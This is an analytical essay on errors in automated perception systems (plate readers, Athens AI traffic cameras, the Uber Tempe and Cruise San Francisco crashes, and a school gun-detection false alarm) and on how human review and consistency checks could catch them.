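In August 2020, a plate reader in Aurora, Colorado, flagged a blue SUV with Colorado plates because a stolen motorcycle from Montana had the same plate number. The motorcycle was yellow, according to Reason's *The Cops Who Drew Guns and Forced an Innocent Family To Lie*. Officers drew their guns and made four girls from the driver's family, aged 6 to 17, lie face down on the pavement.

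The Institute for Justice lists this Aurora case as a misread, but the plate reader apparently got the characters right. Sentinel Colorado's *No charges for Aurora cops who drew guns on handcuffed Black girls* reports that the police chief said the readers searched by number only, not by state, make or model. An officer checked with a dispatcher, who told him the SUV was stolen, but he did not look up the plate in a national database, which would have shown the different state and make. The SUV had been stolen that February and recovered three days later, which may have made the alert more believable. WGCU (2021) reports that a prosecutor called the outcome "unacceptable and preventable" but filed no charges against the two officers who made the stop.

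Software that could tell an SUV from a motorcycle could have rejected this match. Aurora's cameras now record color and make as well as the plate, according to the Aurora Police Department's *Camera Technology*, but these details help only if someone compares them with the hot list entry.

Even an exact match of make and color is weak evidence, because many cars share both. In 2025, San Diego officers were looking for a red Alfa Romeo after an attempted carjacking and had no plate number. Flock's system found a red Alfa Romeo, and officers arrested its three occupants, one of whom spent nearly a month in jail. The Institute for Justice reports that the car had been five miles away at the time of the crime. The matching make and color made the error look more convincing, but checking the time and place would have ruled the car out. In Seattle, officers stopped a driver at gunpoint after confirming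 a stolen plate. Someone had put the plate on a car of the same make, model and color as the one it came from, and only the vehicle identification number showed that it was a different car.

### Correct readings of cars that were not stolen

The Los Angeles audit covers errors that no camera could have avoided. During the two months, officers confirmed 161 alerts as accurate plate matches, but investigation then showed that the vehicles were not stolen. There was nearly one such alert for every two stolen vehicles recovered.

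The alerts came from Axon cameras inside police cars, not from Flock's cameras on poles. According to the audit, officers confirmed 161 alerts and then found that the vehicles were not stolen. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* reports that police pulled over 161 innocent people, but the audit doesn't establish this because it doesn't record how many of the cars were moving or occupied.

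The cameras produced about 50,180 alerts for only 5,911 different plates, partly because several patrol cars at one scene each get an alert for the same car. Officers can select only one outcome from a list, and if they select nothing, the system records "no action taken". The inspector general warns that the data do not completely or accurately measure what officers did.

A typical cause of false alerts is a stolen-car record that nobody updated after police or the owner recovered the car. The Los Angeles Police Department blames delays by other police forces and owners. Entries on California's state list remain until the agency that made them removes them. The county sheriff's entries don't expire either, but the city police department's own manual entries expire after three days. A short expiry period removes outdated entries but also drops cars that are still missing.

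No check on the image can catch these errors, because the camera read the plate correctly. The make, model and color also match the entry, because this is the car that somebody once reported stolen. A sharper camera or a second vision model would only confirm the alert. The mistake is in the reference data, as when a car compares a speed limit sign with an outdated map.

Roseville's second step, asking the agency that listed the plate, can catch an outdated entry if the agency knows the car has been recovered. In another Seattle case, two men told officers that they had recently got their stolen car back and that nobody had reported the recovery yet. A call to the agency would have confirmed the car as stolen. The officers, who had not drawn their guns, investigated and let the men go.

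### Traffic cameras in Athens

In Athens, reviewers looked at pictures of drivers rather than plates. Greece began operating eight cameras there in January 2026 that use AI to detect violations such as using a phone or not wearing a seat belt. Carscoops' *AI Cameras Fined Empty Seats For Not Wearing Seatbelts* reports leaked figures, which the Greek newspaper To Vima attributes to a single traffic police unit from early April to mid-May:

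| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Flagged by the cameras | about 13,000 |
| Reviewed by officers | about 5,500 |
| Dropped because the law doesn't yet allow fines based on average speed | about 3,800 |
| Dropped as vision errors (phones, seat belts and similar) | about 1,300 |
| Confirmed | about 400 |

Carscoops gives an approval rate of 3 percent, or 400 out of 13,000. This understates the cameras' accuracy because it counts 7,500 unreviewed cases as failures. The speeding cases don't measure accuracy either, because officers rejected them for legal reasons. Excluding both groups leaves about 1,700 cases, of which officers confirmed about 400, or 24 percent. The 400 may include red-light violations, so the share for phones and seat belts alone could be lower.

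Some errors were reports of front-seat passengers without seat belts when the seats were empty. A check for a person in the seat could have rejected these. In other cases, the belt blended into a driver's dark shirt, and the software reported that there was no belt. It also mistook dark objects for phones and made errors when drivers vaped or changed gear. Because a driver without a belt or with a phone in hand is plausible, only a closer look at the picture can catch these mistakes.

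Officers in Roseville could drive up to a car and read the plate, but the Athens reviewers had only what the cameras had recorded. If a dark coat hides the belt, nobody can tell from the picture whether the driver is wearing one. A reviewer can prevent an unfair fine by rejecting every doubtful case, but this also lets some offenders go, and the figures don't show how many.

The government describes the results very differently. The ministry of infrastructure and transport counted 2,453 confirmed digital fines between late March and late May. Drivers objected to 420 of them, and the authorities accepted 52 objections, or about 12 percent, mostly for medical emergencies. The newspaper To Vima gives the share of accepted appeals as 2.11 percent, which is probably a share of all the fines, since 52 is about 2.1 percent of 2,453.

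These fines may not have come from the AI cameras. According to another article in To Vima, the eight cameras were on trial and not connected to the ticketing system, and conventional police cameras issued the fines. Even if some of the fines came from AI cameras, a low rate of successful objections would reflect the combined accuracy of the cameras and the reviewers. It would also leave out drivers who paid a wrong fine because objecting was too much trouble.

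Reviewing every case takes a lot of work. Roseville's staff had to examine more than three alerts for each correct one, and the Athens unit had reviewed fewer than half of its cases. A backlog of fines does little harm, but a patrol officer behind a possibly stolen car has to decide within minutes. The Atherton and San Francisco stops show what can happen when officers act before reading the plate.

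### Missed cars and covered plates

Human review starts with an alert, so it can't find a wanted car that the reader missed. In Roseville, supervisors complained in emails about repeated missed reads, and a Flock product manager replied that the company was working on tools to detect them. The published figures don't include a count of missed reads. If a reader gets 93 percent of plates right and wanted cars are no different from others, it will misread or miss the plates of about 7 in 100 wanted cars.

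A second camera down the road might catch some of these errors, but not reliably when dirt is the cause, because the dirt travels with the car and the next camera may make the same mistake. The Roseville plate that cameras misread repeatedly shows that errors can recur in this way.

A missed reading can also lead to a false accusation. Which? describes a man who dropped off his partner at a station on two consecutive days and got a parking charge for staying overnight. The camera had missed his exit on the first day and his entrance on the second. If it had missed only one, the record would have shown two entrances or two exits in a row, and a consistency check could have flagged the error. Because it missed both, the record showed an ordinary entrance and exit. The driver had to prove that he had left, using train tickets and location data from his phone.

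None of these records counts the errors caused by occlusion. Seattle's officers mark each alert as "Accept" or "Misread" without giving a reason. Accounts of Roseville's review mention similar characters and blurry pictures but not how many plates were dirty or partly covered. In the Institute for Justice's list, only the entries for Atherton and York County, South Carolina, mention something covering the plate. However, most entries are a sentence long and may leave out the cause.

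Police departments could fill both gaps with pictures they already store. Someone would have to transcribe a random sample of plates, including those that caused no alert, and note whether anything covered them. Comparing the transcriptions with the readings would show how often the reader fails and how many of the failures are due to dirt, frames and covers.

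## Accident and incident investigations

Police records rarely explain why a camera misread a plate. Crash investigators deal with far fewer cases, but they can often recover what a car's software reported moment by moment and compare it with video of the street. They can then look for the last point at which something could have stopped the error.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a woman pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. A Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental self-driving software hit her at 39 mph and killed her. An Uber operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, but her phone was streaming a television show and she was looking down until about a second before the impact.

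The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. It rules out occlusion, because nothing blocked the view of the woman from the moment the software first detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact. The case is still relevant because the software kept changing its classification of her, which could equally happen with a half-hidden pedestrian.

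| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
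| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for objects with its label. It usually assigned a vehicle or bicycle the goal of following its lane. It assigned no goal to an object labeled "other", so it predicted that the object would stay where it was. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions and treated the object as new. For four seconds it therefore switched between two wrong predictions, neither of which put the woman in the car's path.

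Labeling her correctly as a pedestrian might not have been enough, because the software never assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing a road away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a path from a person's speed only if it had tracked that person continuously as a pedestrian. In Bayesian terms, its prior for a midblock crossing was close to zero. Uber had reason to expect such crossings, since its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators said they routinely met people crossing midblock, and it trained them for this.

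A plausibility check wouldn't have needed to identify the object. A person walking at a normal pace of 1.4 meters per second crosses about a third of one of that road's lanes every second, so the object that the software repeatedly treated as stationary was several feet closer to the car's lane each time. A monitor that links objects by position before comparing their labels, like the one by Chen and colleagues, could in principle have detected both the sideways movement and the changing labels.

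### The one-second pause

The software recognized the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but it didn't brake hard. Uber had programmed it to suppress braking for one second whenever avoiding a collision would require deceleration above 7 m/s² or a very abrupt change in braking. During this pause, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator was meanwhile supposed to take over, but she got no alert when the pause began.

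If the hazard remained after the pause, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this could still prevent the collision. If braking could not prevent it, the software sounded an alert and slowed the vehicle gradually. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

Uber told the NTSB that it had added the pause because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to. The worry was reasonable. In 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents that Uber had recorded in autonomous mode before Tempe, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, though the investigators don't report how many of these followed unnecessary braking. But the pause was a check on a reading, and the car travelled about 60 feet during it.

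I doubt the pause was decisive, since the software had already lost 4.4 seconds by misjudging the woman's path. The software also limited how fast braking could build up, to 5 m/s³. At that rate, it would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking immediately, within those limits, would have reduced the impact speed from 39 to about 35 mph, or to about 23 mph under the 20 m/s³ limit that Uber adopted after the crash.

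Not braking hard when a crash was predicted to be unavoidable was a separate mistake. It treated a crash at 23 mph as no better than one at 39 mph. The prediction could also be wrong, because slowing down gives a pedestrian more time to get out of the way.

The Volvo SUV had its own emergency braking system, which might have caught the Uber system's mistake. Uber had switched it off because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, with its system starting to brake 1.4 seconds before the original impact. The car avoided her in 17, because she had time to move past, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so they probably overstate how well the system would have performed.

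The operator was the remaining check, and the NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, with Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing causes. She had been looking down towards where she had put her phone for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The investigators treat her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, so designers who rely on constant human attention should expect such lapses.

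Uber changed several of these things before it resumed testing in December 2018:

- The software keeps an object's earlier positions when its label changes.
- It can predict that a pedestrian will cross away from a crosswalk.
- It no longer pauses before emergency braking, and it brakes hard even if it can only soften the impact.
- Volvo's emergency braking stays on.

Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the pause. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because Uber was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. The Tempe car had been driving at up to 45 mph, and at higher speeds the software has to decide from farther away and a false alarm is more dangerous. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software identified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision.

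### The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman on a crosswalk in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It hit her at 18.6 mph, stopped, and then drove on about 20 feet with her underneath.

Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Neither is independent in the way an NTSB report is. Smith (2024) points out that the law firm's clients included Cruise and General Motors. Much of the technical analysis is blacked out. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines from the two documents and advises readers to assume that both present Cruise as favorably as possible.

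| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The front bumper hits the woman, and the software registers a side collision |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
| 3.8 | Her body resists the car's movement, and the traction control reacts |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels triggers a stop |
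| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The software had tracked the woman without trouble while she was walking. 4.8 seconds before the taxi hit her, it predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them. But it compared each path only with the taxi's path, so it did not check whether the woman and the Nissan might collide. After the Nissan hit her, the software lost track of her and identified her only intermittently. It finally braked for an unidentified object in the taxi's lane.

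Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided the pedestrian if it had started braking 0.78 seconds before impact, when she landed in its lane. It started braking 0.25 seconds before impact. But Exponent also concludes that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's collision, 2.9 seconds before impact. These two findings are hard to reconcile. The evidence better supports the claim that a human driver probably couldn't have reacted in time.

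At the moment of impact, the woman was so close to the taxi that its own body largely hid her from the lidar. The collision detector used the last track of her position, which was inaccurate, and classified the crash as a side collision. The software therefore pulled the car over to the edge of the road instead of making an emergency stop and staying there, as it should have for a frontal collision.

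A map error then compounded the misreading. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, which should have counted as a suitable place to stop, but the map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the software moved the taxi to find a better place. Speed limit systems have the same weakness when they compare a sign with an outdated map.

Better object recognition would not necessarily have helped. According to Exponent, the software responds to a collision with any object other than a vehicle as if it had hit a pedestrian, so the missing label made no difference after the impact. The software had the position wrong, and a check would have needed evidence about position to catch that error.

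A wide-angle camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the taxi finally stopped. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. This was a failure of amodal completion with the most serious consequences, since two visible legs beside a wheel imply a person under the car. The side-collision reading also fits poorly with the fact that the taxi had braked for something in front of it a quarter of a second earlier.

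A much cruder consistency check ended the dragging. One rear wheel had turned by a different amount than the others, and the accumulated difference put the software into a restricted mode that made the taxi stop. The check didn't use cameras or lidar, so it could work even when the woman was hidden from them. But it couldn't identify a pedestrian, and the taxi had to move for four seconds before the difference was large enough to trigger it. Without the check, the taxi might have continued for up to 100 feet.

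### When waiting is the safer choice

Koopman argues that the taxi should have stayed still until remote staff had looked at the scene. It waited only about a twentieth of a second. The staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the taxi was already pulling over. One later described seeing the woman flung onto the hood and hearing the bumps. A ten-second pause might therefore have been enough, although the staff might still not have realized where she was.

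Tempe and San Francisco seem to support opposite conclusions about delay because the cars would do different things while waiting. Uber's car kept going at more than 40 mph during its check, while a stationary Cruise taxi would have blocked a lane. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed its software to move promptly because stranded robotaxis had brought it so much criticism. Blocked streets can do harm, for example by delaying an ambulance, but a few seconds of obstruction is far less serious than driving over someone. A system can check before acting if it can wait safely. Otherwise, it needs to start a cautious response, such as moderate braking, while the check is still running.

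Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles in November 2023. It told the US road safety agency, NHTSA, that after a collision the cars might pull over when they should stay still, for instance when a pedestrian is low on the ground in front of the car. Cruise said that with the update, the taxi would have remained stationary on October 2. The update fixes the car's response to a collision, but Cruise doesn't claim in the recall notice that the new software can locate a person under the car. It also doesn't estimate how often taxis would now block traffic after a minor bump.

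### A canceled gun alert in Baltimore County

Baltimore County's public schools in Maryland use software from the company Omnilert to search the pictures from about 9,500 cameras for guns. On October 20, 2025, it flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student who was sitting outside Kenwood High School with friends after football practice. He had been eating a bag of Doritos. The statement by Baltimore County Public Schools (2025), issued jointly with the police and a county councilman, gives this sequence:

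| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The software issues an alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police department liaison review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Allen told The Baltimore Banner that officers pointed their guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. They found only the Doritos bag.

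Accounts differ on what the software mistook for a gun. An Omnilert spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. Maryland's inspector general for education, whose findings The Baltimore Banner reported that November, concluded that the position and angle of the student's hand caused the error. He was holding an unidentified item near his hip that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. If so, this was partly a case of occlusion, because a hand covers most of a small object and the visible part isn't always enough to distinguish a pistol from a snack. The reading was plausible enough that no simple rule would have rejected it.

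The inspector general found no racial bias in the alert, reasoning that the software doesn't consider race. Allen's grandfather disputes the finding and also questions whether the principal would have called the police about white students. Software can make more errors for one racial group without using race as an input, so the reported reasoning doesn't fully resolve his objection.

Three people looked at the picture and correctly rejected the reading within two minutes, without needing a better camera or a second model. Canceling the alert kept these reviewers from calling the police, but it didn't stop anyone else who had received it. Fifteen people got the alert, which the district sends to principals for awareness, not for them to act on.

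The principal opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the video to look at the student's hand. The inspector general noted that someone zooming in on a phone could miss the message canceling the alert. The principal noticed that message only after the police had cleared the school grounds. Three reviewers had dismissed the original warning of a possible gun, but the officers were told of a person with a weapon. Something similar can happen with plate readers when officers treat an alert as confirmed before anyone has read the plate.

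The district could have sent the alert to the reviewers first and to everyone else only after they confirmed it. That would have prevented this incident, but it would also delay the alert by a minute or two when a gun was real, which is long enough to matter in a shooting. The inspector general recommended smaller changes: reviewing how many people get alerts, having staff use the Omnilert app so that everyone sees the same information, and training twice a year. The district said it would adopt the recommendations. Displaying "canceled" across the picture in the app would be a simple safeguard, because nobody could then enlarge the hand without seeing the word.

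False alarms on this system are routine. Staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1 percent required a call to the police. As with the seat belt cameras, this is probably largely because the target is rare. With a stricter threshold, the software would miss more guns, and it already misses some. According to ArcaMax, an Omnilert system failed to detect the weapon used in a shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025.

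### From one case to a rate

Each of these cases shows how a failure happened. Since all the cars in a fleet run nearly the same software, one well-documented failure can justify changing every one of them, as Cruise did with its 950 vehicles. A single case is much weaker evidence of how often the failure occurs. The Tempe route had been driven about 50,000 times, and the software had presumably relabeled other pedestrians on some of those trips, but the NTSB does not report how often.

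The San Francisco crash was the first in which a Cruise car injured a pedestrian, after more than five million miles of driving. One event is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about one per 900,000 miles and one per 200 million. That range covers pedestrian injuries of any kind. The more specific error of losing track of a person under the car could be far rarer, or it could have gone unnoticed after collisions with objects. For Baltimore County, the number of canceled alerts that still led to a police response is missing.

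Investigators also see few errors that a check caught in time. The wheel mismatch that stopped the Cruise taxi is known only because the taxi stopped too late to prevent an injury.

In 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a student in Santa Monica, California. The student reported minor injuries. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on January 28, and the NTSB is conducting its own investigation, which had not determined a probable cause as of September 2026. If something hid the student until the last moment, investigators could use the car's recorded data to determine how fast it was approaching the hidden area and how long it had to react once the student came into view.
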